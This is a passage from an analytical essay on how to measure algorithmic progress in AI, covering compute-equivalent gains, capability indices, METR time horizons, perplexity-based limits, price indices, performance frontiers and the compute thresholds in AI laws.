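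Reasoning can't explain all of the fast catch-up. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and trained it with roughly a tenth of the compute. With reasoning, the newer model easily beat the older one. But the two were already close before fine-tuning and reasoning training, so most of the tenfold saving must have come from pre-training, including its data.

### Gains that grow with compute

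The weakest claim is that nothing in the rates overstates progress by much. Compounded from 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues' rate implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where that gain came from. The improvements they tested at small scale amounted to less than 10×. Estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models added another factor of less than 10, for a total of less than 100×.

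They attribute most of the difference to two improvements whose benefits grow with scale: the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, and DeepMind's correction to the balance between model size and training text. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023 models, these give gains of 352× and 3.7×. The other improvements multiply this by about 2.6, for a total of 3,360×. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

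This changes what a rate of 3× a year means. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, developers made two very good changes and gained more and more from them as their training runs grew, rather than relying on a steady supply of new ideas to keep making training cheaper. A developer whose budget stayed small would have gained much less. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the period, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives in ten years.

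*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme case to show why this matters for forecasts. In this case, capability equals training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality counts only up to the level of compute available. While compute keeps growing, better algorithms raise capability in proportion, and a researcher would measure rapid algorithmic progress. If compute stops growing, capability soon stops growing too, however much the algorithms improve. The rate measured while compute was growing would therefore not be a lower bound on the rate afterward.

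One reply is that the 352× figure depends on extending the LSTM's curve by five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when they made the difference in slope between the two designs 25% larger or smaller. But this check assumes that the curves stay straight, and nobody has trained LSTMs large enough to find out. Another reply is that the total is sensitive to details, since an earlier version of the paper arrived at 6,930×, about twice the current total.

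Even the larger total is 6.5× short of 22,000×. Better data or many small improvements that the experiments missed could explain the gap. So could mixture-of-experts models, if their gain is larger than the constant 2× that Gundlach and colleagues assume. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7× at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 20× at $10^{20}$ FLOP, growing with compute in both cases. The studies disagree widely, but either figure would close much of the gap and make progress more dependent on scale.

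Anson Ho doubts that scale alone can explain progress, because models improved a great deal in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains that improvement more easily.

The most important reply is that algorithmic gains still count even if they depend on scale. If the extrapolation is right, a company that trains at $10^{22}$ FLOP gets results that an LSTM would need hundreds of times more compute to match. The 3× rate doesn't overstate the gains of companies at the frontier, but it does overstate what a developer on a fixed budget gained and what anyone should expect if compute stops growing.

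For the same reason, the low rates from small experiments are poor evidence that frontier progress is slow. Patel and Han note that their models were too small to benefit from many of the changes they tested. Small experiments can also overstate frontier progress. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun contest, says some speedrun tricks work only on small models. Speedrun entries imply a gain of 6.8× from 2019 to 2023, while the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues predict 2.9×. Gundlach suspects that tuning to the contest explains part of the difference.

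### Distillation, tuned data and uneven developers

Distillation makes catch-up look faster, because the count leaves out the stronger model's compute, as it did for DistilBERT.

MIRI's analysis deliberately includes distilled models because existing models will normally be available to help train new ones. That is reasonable for estimating how quickly others can copy an ability, but the result does not show an equally large improvement in methods for training a model from scratch. Distilled models are hard to exclude because companies often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

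The "lines on a graph" approach can also overstate progress when the first model to reach a capability level used more compute than it needed. In MIRI's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to score 45 on the index. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute. The line for that level starts from Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for its score, so the drop doesn't mean that training became ten times more efficient in a week. Leaving out Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, lowers the weighted average from about 57× to 44× and leaves the median at 16×, so this problem alone doesn't explain the high rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied a similar method to a different index and found rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, but had too little data to test whether the gains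 depended on scale.

Training data that resembles the tests is another source of bias. Beren Millidge argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really data progress. He notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs vastly better than Meta's Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training set-up. He attributes nearly all of the difference to data, which for Qwen3 includes large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages and probably retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, though Millidge agrees that this doesn't matter. Still, a benchmark-based rate counts gains on the tested skills and misses losses elsewhere.

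In Patel and Han's experiment, for example, models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the 2019 collection of web pages. The tests were multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, for which patents and court opinions are little help. A test of legal or programming skill might well have reversed the ranking and shown progress for that year instead of a decline.

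Benchmark tuning makes Ho only slightly more sceptical of the fast rates, because some of the models' skills carry over to tasks outside the tests. Perplexity on a fixed collection of ordinary text is also much harder to improve by training on exam questions, and Ho and colleagues still found progress of nearly 3× a year on that measure.

But their estimate assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good methods. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) considers what happens if they don't. Suppose companies with better methods need less text to build a leading model, so they use less. Models trained on more text then won't look much better than the others, and the statistical fit will underestimate how much extra text helps. Because losses still fell over the years, the fit will attribute too much of that fall to better algorithms.

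In the loss formula, the exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly extra training text lowers the loss. Experiments that hold the method fixed find a $\beta$ of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated exponential growth rate is inversely proportional to $\beta$, so it might be about nine times too high. A rate of 2.7× a year would then shrink to about 1.1×.

Whitfill calls this a first pass, because the two values could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the sizes of the models in their data. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if companies with the best methods also collect the most text. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year is estimated as 93% when the bias is in one direction and 16.5% when it is in the other. Ho, whose own paper is being criticized, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating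 rebuttal."

### The cost of old results and the value of new ideas

For the cost of matching an old result, the published rates are not lower bounds, and some are probably too high. How much too high depends on who is trying to match the result. A developer with a small, fixed budget and no stronger model to learn from should probably expect a rate closer to the 1.6× to 2.2× a year of the small experiments than to 16×. A company that can train on a stronger model's outputs, and that cares mainly about benchmark scores, may well see costs fall by 10× or more a year. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute the major developers needed for a low MMLU-Pro score, first reached in January 2023, fell 50-fold in at most a little over two years. Part of that fall came from techniques that individual companies kept to themselves, so it was not available to everyone.

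It is harder to tell how much ideas contribute at the frontier, and the best evidence that they contribute little comes from the same study. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in their first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, GPT-4.5. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between them, and the share of performance that compute explains rose from 77% to 88%. Growth in compute alone could account for the entire improvement. If it does, ideas contributed little to the best models' gains, and the published rates don't understate that contribution.

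But GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training, so the comparison leaves out the largest change in methods of that period. It also uses a multiple-choice exam, which can't measure abilities such as repairing software with tools. And it attributes gains to compute that depended on ideas. Patel and Han argue that better model designs mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable, for example by keeping very large training runs stable and fitting them into memory. Without those changes, much of the 5,000-fold increase in compute would have been wasted or impossible, but a regression on compute attributes the whole benefit to compute.

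The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6× a year for efficiency. It adds that algorithmic advances can also enable "qualitatively new capabilities", but gives no rate for them. The published rates probably understate the total contribution of ideas, because they leave out the first appearance of an ability, as OpenAI's researchers argued in 2020 about AlexNet, and because many of them leave out reasoning and tools. Choosing a number above 3× would not correct for this, because some abilities have no compute equivalent.

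## Which other measures register new abilities?

Measures of how fast compute requirements fall start from a result that some model has already achieved, so they leave out the first time a model achieved it. Other measures fix something else, such as a set of tests or a body of text, on which a new model can outperform all earlier ones.

| Measure | What it holds fixed | What it registers | What it misses |
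|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | A collection of tests | Better scores than any earlier model's | Abilities that none of the tests require |
| Time horizon | A set of software tasks and a success rate | Success at longer tasks | Other kinds of work |
| Perplexity | A collection of text | Better prediction than any earlier model's | Everything developers add after pre-training |
| Quality-adjusted output | Tiers of performance | Falling prices and growing use | The arrival of a new tier |
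| Frontier of performance and costs | Cost when comparing performance, and the reverse | Any result no earlier system matched at the same cost | The size of the gain |

### One scale for many tests

No single test can follow AI for long. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, although the second was far more capable. Its reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a test is

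$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the test's difficulty and $\alpha$ describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Because $\sigma$ is an S-curve between 0 and 1, a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The best fit to all the scores gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models gain about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

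The fit uses no information about compute. To estimate algorithmic progress, the researchers add a second equation:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

$F$ is training compute, $k$ is how much capability rises with compute, and $b$ is the quality of the method. The estimate of $k$ comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share one method and differ in size. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

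With $k$ known, each model's score and compute determine its $b$. Among the leading models that were not distilled, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would need $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ times as much, so algorithms improved about 6× a year. The plausible range is 1× to 50×, mainly because the Llama families give different values of $k$. Llama 2 gives $k = 0.20$ and a rate of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives $k = 0.12$ and 20× a year. A smaller $k$ means added compute raises scores less, so more of the improvement is attributed to algorithms.

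The same rise in $b$ means that a developer with a fixed compute budget gains about 0.3 units a year. This figure can be calculated even if no earlier model reached the new level. As a rough check, the researchers compared successive models trained with nearly the same compute and found gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4.

All of this assumes that $k$ stays the same while $b$ rises, but the researchers warn that $k$ may change. Suppose a new method raises $k$ from 0.168 to 0.20 and matches the old method at $10^{21}$ FLOP. The old method would need 2.4 times as much compute to match the new one at $10^{23}$ FLOP, and 5.8 times as much at $10^{25}$. A single yearly rate would then describe only one scale. The researchers had too few leading models at very different scales to test whether $k$ changes.

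### What an index leaves out

A new ability affects the index only through tests that require it. If every model has scored close to zero on a test, the scores show that the test is hard but not how hard. The researchers suspected that they had therefore overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests. In December 2025 they rated the hardest ones as well beyond the best models' abilities, but nine months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on one of these, FrontierMath's Tier 4.

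The index also describes each model with one number, so a model that gained one ability and nothing else would rise only a little. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. The researchers also left out systems that combine a model with software built for a single test, so tools raise a model's score mainly when a test supplies them to every model.

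A rating can leave out abilities that a model lacks. Epoch AI, which now publishes a rescaled version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, appears to ignore image tests when it rates a model that cannot process images. This is a fair way to rate the model's other skills, but it means that learning to process images may not raise the model's rating.

Training models to do well on the tests seems to be a smaller problem. The researchers compared tests whose results AI companies publish with tests that companies ignore. Models' estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on the published tests, about a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference was not statistically significant.

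The index can also show a change of pace. The best models gained 0.352 units a year until about April 2024 and 0.689 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in the same month and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Reasoning training is a likely cause, although OpenAI released o1 five months after the break in the index. The method for finding such breaks is also unreliable, because it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

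Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, at about the same time as the models changed. Newer tests tend to separate models more sharply than older ones. If the new tests happened to favour the skills developers were improving, the index would rise faster even with steady growth in general ability.

### Points or hours

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret, because its unit is hours of skilled human work. METR describes a model's chance of completing a software task as

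$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs for the task and $h$ is the model's horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 293 minutes, and that of Opus 4.6, released the following February, at 719 minutes, or about 12 hours. Much stronger models have appeared since, but these estimates were already near the upper limit of METR's tasks, where the uncertainty is very large.

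Horizons have grown exponentially, while the capability index has grown in a nearly straight line. The two pictures come from much the same data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares models that have both measurements and finds that

$$\text{horizon in minutes} \approx e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

The index explains about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Because $C$ is in the exponent, adding 0.55 to the index multiplies the horizon by about 7.6. Steady progress on the index therefore appears as exponential growth when the horizon is plotted in hours.

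Neither graph shows how fast capability itself is growing, because that would need an axis on which equal steps stand for equal improvements. Nobody has shown that index points or hours measure ability this way, as metres do length. The spacing on the index comes from the choice of an S-curve, which counts a rise from 88% to 95% on a test about as much as a rise from 27% to 50%. The researchers also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the first rise counts for less than a third as much as the second. Both fitted the scores equally well, so the data don't show which spacing is right.

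Hours of work have a true zero, but using them as a measure of capability gives odd results. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one upgrade, made in under three months, would have been a larger advance than all previous AI research combined. On a logarithmic scale it is 1.3 doublings, or about five months of progress at the rate METR has seen since 2024, one doubling every four months. The size of the increase also depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. For tasks that the models complete 80% of the time, the horizon rose by only about 40%.

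The exponential growth in horizons may also reflect how human working time increases with difficulty. If the time a person needs multiplies each time a task gets one step harder, a model that improves by one step a year will have an exponentially growing horizon. The growth in hours would be real, but it wouldn't mean that the model's skill was growing exponentially. Hours may still be the more useful scale for economic questions, because employers pay for working time. METR cautions that success on its tidy software tasks doesn't translate directly into other work.

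These problems affect some claims about the size of a gain more than others. If one model is better than another, it usually remains so when the scale changes, but "twice as capable" has no fixed meaning. Claims of acceleration depend on the axis. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* plots the logarithm of the horizon, which makes the earlier trend roughly straight, and looks for a bend. On a graph of plain hours, progress is always accelerating. The bend in 2024 shows that the earlier pattern changed, but not that capability began to grow nearly twice as fast.

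Claims measured in time are somewhat more reliable. *Over eight months of progress in two* uses the index to argue that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months with Claude Mythos Preview. Stretching the axis moves the model and the earlier trend together, so the lead in months stays about the same. But Mythos Preview was ahead of all earlier models, so the estimate relies on extending the trend, and stretching the axis can turn a straight trend into a curve.

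A compute-equivalent gain avoids the problem of scale because it depends only on whether two scores are equal. If a small model matches a large one on a test, their scores still match after taking logarithms or rescaling in any other way. Measuring progress at fixed capability has this advantage, but it requires an older model at the same level, and no such model exists for a new ability.

Epoch AI makes its index less abstract by converting each value back into expected scores on particular tests. Readers can then see which tests a model at a given level should pass, even if the distance between two levels has no fixed meaning.

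### Perplexity as a limit

Perplexity has a precise scale, and a model can set a new record on it without an older model for comparison. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI developers use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has tested its models on internal code excluded from their training data.

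On this code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematics problems once their loss reached about 0.76. The probability they gave a typical correct token rose from 37% to 47%. That change looks small beside what the models learned to do, so loss is another scale that poorly reflects the size of an advance. Pachocki's proposal doesn't require loss to be proportional to ability, only a line that developers agree not to cross until their monitoring of AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, followed with a broader call for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up.

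A limit on perplexity would register progress that a limit on compute misses. If a developer finds a way to train twice as efficiently, its model's perplexity falls while its compute stays the same. Tenobrus, a METR commentator quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), therefore considers the metric a better direction than compute alone, but doubts that it is exactly the right one. Mowshowitz thinks it is a good candidate to be one of several measures.

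Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he argues that, as the basis of a limit, loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

GPT-4o and o1 illustrate the first drawback. The Rupture Brief reports figures from Kaplan that put both models' loss near 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on a capability index and o1 scores 142.5. The equal losses fit the common assumption that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o. Measured by perplexity, o1 was no improvement on GPT-4o. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places the two models 0.51 units apart, which is nearly a year of progress at the frontier.

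The formula from that paper, with $k$ at 0.168, converts the 0.51-unit gap into a 21-fold increase in training compute. The three Llama families give anything from 13× to 70×. The 21-fold figure is higher than the estimate of about 10× for early reasoning models on individual tests, but the two match reasonably well given how uncertain $k$ is. The same advance can therefore count as zero, 11 months or a 21-fold increase in training compute, depending on the measure.

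Companies could easily game this measure, partly because each would test itself on its own private code. Kaplan points out in his post that Anthropic's loss and OpenAI's aren't comparable. A company that wanted to stay under a limit could also choose text that is harder to predict. Kaplan raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

The third drawback is that a cap on pre-training alone gives companies an incentive to keep improving their models by scaling up reinforcement learning, which the cap doesn't measure. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path." This objection is strongest against a limit based only on loss. Kaplan describes Pachocki's common limits as based on loss and other measurements, and the objection would be weaker if those included a good measure of post-training.

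### The price of something nobody could buy

Statisticians have a similar difficulty with new products. A price index compares what the same goods cost in two periods, and a new product has no price in the earlier one. In 1940 the economist John Hicks proposed using a reservation price for the earlier period, the lowest price at which nobody would buy the product. The product's arrival then counts as a price drop from the reservation price to the launch price.

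Suppose nobody would pay $100 a month for a new service, 1,000 people buy it at its launch price of $40, and demand rises steadily as the price falls. The launch gives buyers $30,000 a month in value beyond what they pay. If the price then drops to $20, they gain about $23,000 a month more. An index that begins at the launch price includes the second gain but misses the larger first one. OpenAI's researchers were concerned about the same omission when they measured progress from AlexNet onwards.

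The omission can have a large effect. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) cites Jerry Hausman's 1999 study of mobile phones, which official US price statistics were slow to include. He found that the delay caused the statistics to overstate the rise in telecommunications prices by about 2.3 percentage points a year.

A reservation price and the compute that an old method would need to match a new one are both points on an unobserved part of a curve, so both depend heavily on the curve's assumed shape. But a reservation price can exist even if the old technology could never do the job, because buyers may have a highest price they would pay for a service that was impossible to provide last year.

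Korinek and McKelvey estimate how much AI the United States produces after adjusting for quality. They group models into performance tiers and track the monthly price of the cheapest model in each tier. They combine the monthly changes into one index, which falls about 97% a year, or 35-fold. Because models' answers also get about 2.2 times longer each year, the price of AI at a given quality falls 16-fold a year. For training they use Ho and colleagues' figure of 3× a year. Spending on computing for AI grew about 2.4-fold in each of 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted output grew nearly 24-fold.

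Korinek and McKelvey's method doesn't register the arrival of a new ability. A new top tier enters the price index only in the month after it appears. If a tier appears in March at $10 and costs $8 in April, the index records nothing for it in March and a 20% fall in April. They do this on purpose, because otherwise each new tier would artificially inflate the index. The new ability still affects the total if customers spend more on AI to get it, but a dollar spent on it counts the same as a dollar spent on any other AI service. The training figure has a similar gap, since Ho and colleagues' rate leaves out reasoning training.

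Korinek and McKelvey suggest that as AI becomes useful across the economy, buyers may compare its price with the wages of people who did the work before, instead of with the price of older AI. This would give some new abilities a starting price. If a specialist charges $200 for a task and a model is the first to do it equally well, for $2, the price of the task falls 100-fold on the day the model appears. The comparison doesn't work for things that people could never do, and it needs better evidence than test scores that the model's work is as good as a person's. Korinek and McKelvey call the link between benchmark scores and economic value uncertain.

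### Performance and several costs at once

Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, proposed keeping a system's performance separate from the resources it uses. They list eight resources: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human effort, computation, network facilities and time. A system is on the frontier unless another system performs at least as well, uses no more of any resource, and is better on at least one of these measures. They count anything that expands the frontier as an advance.

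Here is how that would work for some invented models, with only two costs:

| Model | Cost to train | Cost per answer | Score | Why it expanded the frontier when it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, an ordinary model | $1 million | 1 cent | 50% | It was the first |
| B, a larger ordinary model | $10 million | 3 cents | 60% | It had the best score so far |
| C, model A with reasoning training | $1.1 million | 30 cents | 60% | It matched B with a cheaper training run |
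| D, a model distilled from A | $0.1 million | 0.5 cents | 50% | It matched A at a lower cost |
| E, a larger reasoning model | $11 million | 90 cents | 75% | It had the best score so far |

Model D pushes A off the frontier, while B and C stay on it. Model E counts as an advance even though it is the most expensive model to train and run, and nobody has to estimate what the old method would have needed to reach 75%. Only the order of the scores matters, so the same models are on the frontier whether scores are percentages, index points or hours. The frontier is therefore the only one of these measures that can record a first achievement, include its costs and avoid the problem of scale.

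A particular user can still turn the table into a single ranking. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe a utility function that subtracts the user's costs from the benefit of better performance. They also spread the cost of building a system over all its uses. Model B costs $8.9 million more to train than C but saves 27 cents per answer, so B is cheaper above about 33 million answers. A research team with a few thousand hard questions would choose C and a search engine would choose B, but neither choice shows that one model is the larger advance.

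The frontier can't be used to measure the size of an advance, because measuring the area it gained would bring back the problem of scale. It also becomes less selective as the number of resources it includes grows. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues plotted 22 results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against power consumption, and most were not on the frontier. With eight resources, a system can stay on the frontier by using slightly less than its rivals of only one. Companies rarely publish their use of most of these resources, so outsiders could not draw the full frontier today.

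Simpler versions leave out part of the idea. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) uses a frontier of performance against computing resources and recommends equal credit for two kinds of progress: higher performance from more compute, and the same performance from less. A method that reaches a new score with the same compute fits neither description.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends a portfolio of measures, each with a stated role. The portfolio includes the compute needed for a fixed level of performance and curves that show how a model's score changes with tokens, repeated attempts and tools. Testing every model with one fixed budget can understate what some models can do or change how the models rank. A curve for each model would show whether a new ability appears at a price ordinary users pay or only with a thousand times as much thinking.

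## Who gains from each kind of progress, and what does that mean for regulation?

A new ability is usually available at first only to the few companies that can pay for the largest training runs, and it spreads as its cost falls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes this pattern to two effects of greater compute efficiency. The access effect makes existing results cheaper, so more developers can reach them. The performance effect gives every developer a better result for the same money, so the richest ones go beyond anything achieved before.

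### Three developers on one curve

On the invented scaling curve from earlier, the old method scores 50% with $10^{24}$ FLOP, and each doubling of compute adds five points. Suppose methods become twice as efficient every year, three developers keep their budgets fixed, and a useful ability appears at a score of 65%.

| Developer | Budget (FLOP) | Score at the start | Years until it reaches 65% | Largest developer's score by then |
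|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4 × 10²⁴ | 60% | 1 | 65% |
| Medium | 1 × 10²⁴ | 50% | 3 | 75% |
| Small | 0.125 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 6 | 90% |

The large developer leads the small one by 25 points at the start and still does six years later, when both have the ability. The lead shrinks only when performance nears its ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later improvements mainly helped other developers catch up.

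Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions. Large companies increase their budgets faster than others, which widens the gap. They also keep their methods secret. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. An unpublished improvement raises its owner's performance but gives others no access until they rediscover it.

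A company that releases a model's parameters can't take them back. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that new frontier abilities are likely to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year.

### Adding an ability to someone else's model

Some improvements produce only one of the two effects. Distillation widens access to existing capabilities without improving the best models. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that researchers fine-tuned on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT, which probably took about ten times as much compute to train, and the fine-tuning added only about 2.5% to Orca's training compute. The same method could not have improved GPT-4. In contrast, an improvement whose gains grow with scale mostly benefits developers who can afford to train large models.

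A developer with a small budget can extend a model's abilities by adding cheap post-training improvements to one that somebody else paid to train. Davidson and colleagues put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million. Fine-tuning at 1% of that cost would be $500,000, and some of the techniques they studied cost less than 0.01%, or $5,000. Tools and scaffolds may need no training. An outsider could therefore be the first to show a new ability, perhaps one that the model's developer did not expect.

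An outsider still needs a strong model to start from, and the low cost of reasoning training may not last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that companies could scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months. Once it costs as much as pre-training, the largest developers regain the advantage.

### The safety buffer

Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release shows only what it can do with the additions that exist at the time. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best available additions and treating the results as a lower bound. They also propose a safety buffer, so that protective measures, such as restricting the release, begin before the model reaches the level of ability the developer considers dangerous. They point to Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10%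 of the time and set the warning level at passing half of the tasks.

In the worked example for compute-equivalent gains, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of success by four. Suppose that a 50% success rate would be dangerous, and that after release someone may find an addition worth 20 times the training compute. That addition would multiply the odds by about six, so to leave a large enough buffer, the developer has to act when the model succeeds 14% of the time. If the addition were worth five times the compute, the developer could wait until the success rate reaches 28%.

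This works only if the model already has some success. A model that cannot operate laboratory equipment scores zero until somebody connects it, even if it is close to dangerous. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers can rely less on buffers if they watch how customers use a model and block risky additions. Developers can do this when the model runs on their own computers, but once they release the parameters, the buffer is the main protection left.

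### Compute thresholds in law

The main laws on advanced AI use training compute to determine whom they cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same threshold in the text published by the New York State Senate, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same figure for Illinois.

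| Law | Training compute above | Heavier duties for developers with | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | No separate revenue test | Since August 2025 for these models |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | From January 2027 |

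New York first planned to identify large developers by their spending on compute. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original law covered companies that spent more than $5 million on a single model and more than $100 million in total. JD Supra, a legal news site, notes that it also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The amended act's definitions contain no clause on distilled models.

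California and New York count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the $10^{26}$ FLOP threshold, so reasoning training is included. Tools, scaffolds and longer thinking do not count, because they use no training compute. A "frontier developer" must also have used, or intend to use, that much compute on the model. A company that adds $10^{24}$ FLOP of fine-tuning to somebody else's model therefore appears to fall outside the definition.

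### Slow erosion and sudden jumps

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and a common estimate is about $2 \times 10^{25}$. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, a developer could match GPT-4 in December 2026 with about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a thirtieth of the EU threshold. If it falls tenfold a year, about $4 \times 10^{21}$ would be enough.

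The difference matters a great deal for monitoring. Ignoring memory limits, a single machine with eight H100 chips running at full speed would have needed 79 years for GPT-4's original training run. It would need about 15 months for the first reduced run and five days for the second.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. In *The Closing Window*, he argues that governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller computing clusters as algorithms improve. If one consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, he thinks compute-based rules would probably become unworkable. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so he thinks a halt of more than a few months would need restrictions on research as well.

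This erosion is gradual, so a legislature could in principle keep up with it, but a new method can erode a threshold all at once. The roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning training equals about two years of erosion at the threefold rate. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can now get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

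GPT-5 is a real example of this. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times more training compute than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which it outperformed on coding, search and many other useful tasks. A threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the stronger GPT-5. OpenAI's other models might still have brought the company under the law, but California requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, and GPT-5 would not have counted as one under that threshold.

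GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI does not expect this to become normal. It thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because it lacked the time, data and experimental compute needed to apply the new methods to a larger one. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so a rule based on a developer's total compute would still have covered the company.

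### Capping the compute used for research

If better methods erode thresholds, governments might try to slow the methods by limiting the compute that researchers can use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used in the papers that introduced 36 pre-training innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of these innovations, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. The Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with much of the progress since 2012, would have been allowed under both caps. Its inventors used about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on eight much older chips.

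Nine of the 36 advances needed almost no FLOP, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a model. Some still need a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a way of spreading a large model over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

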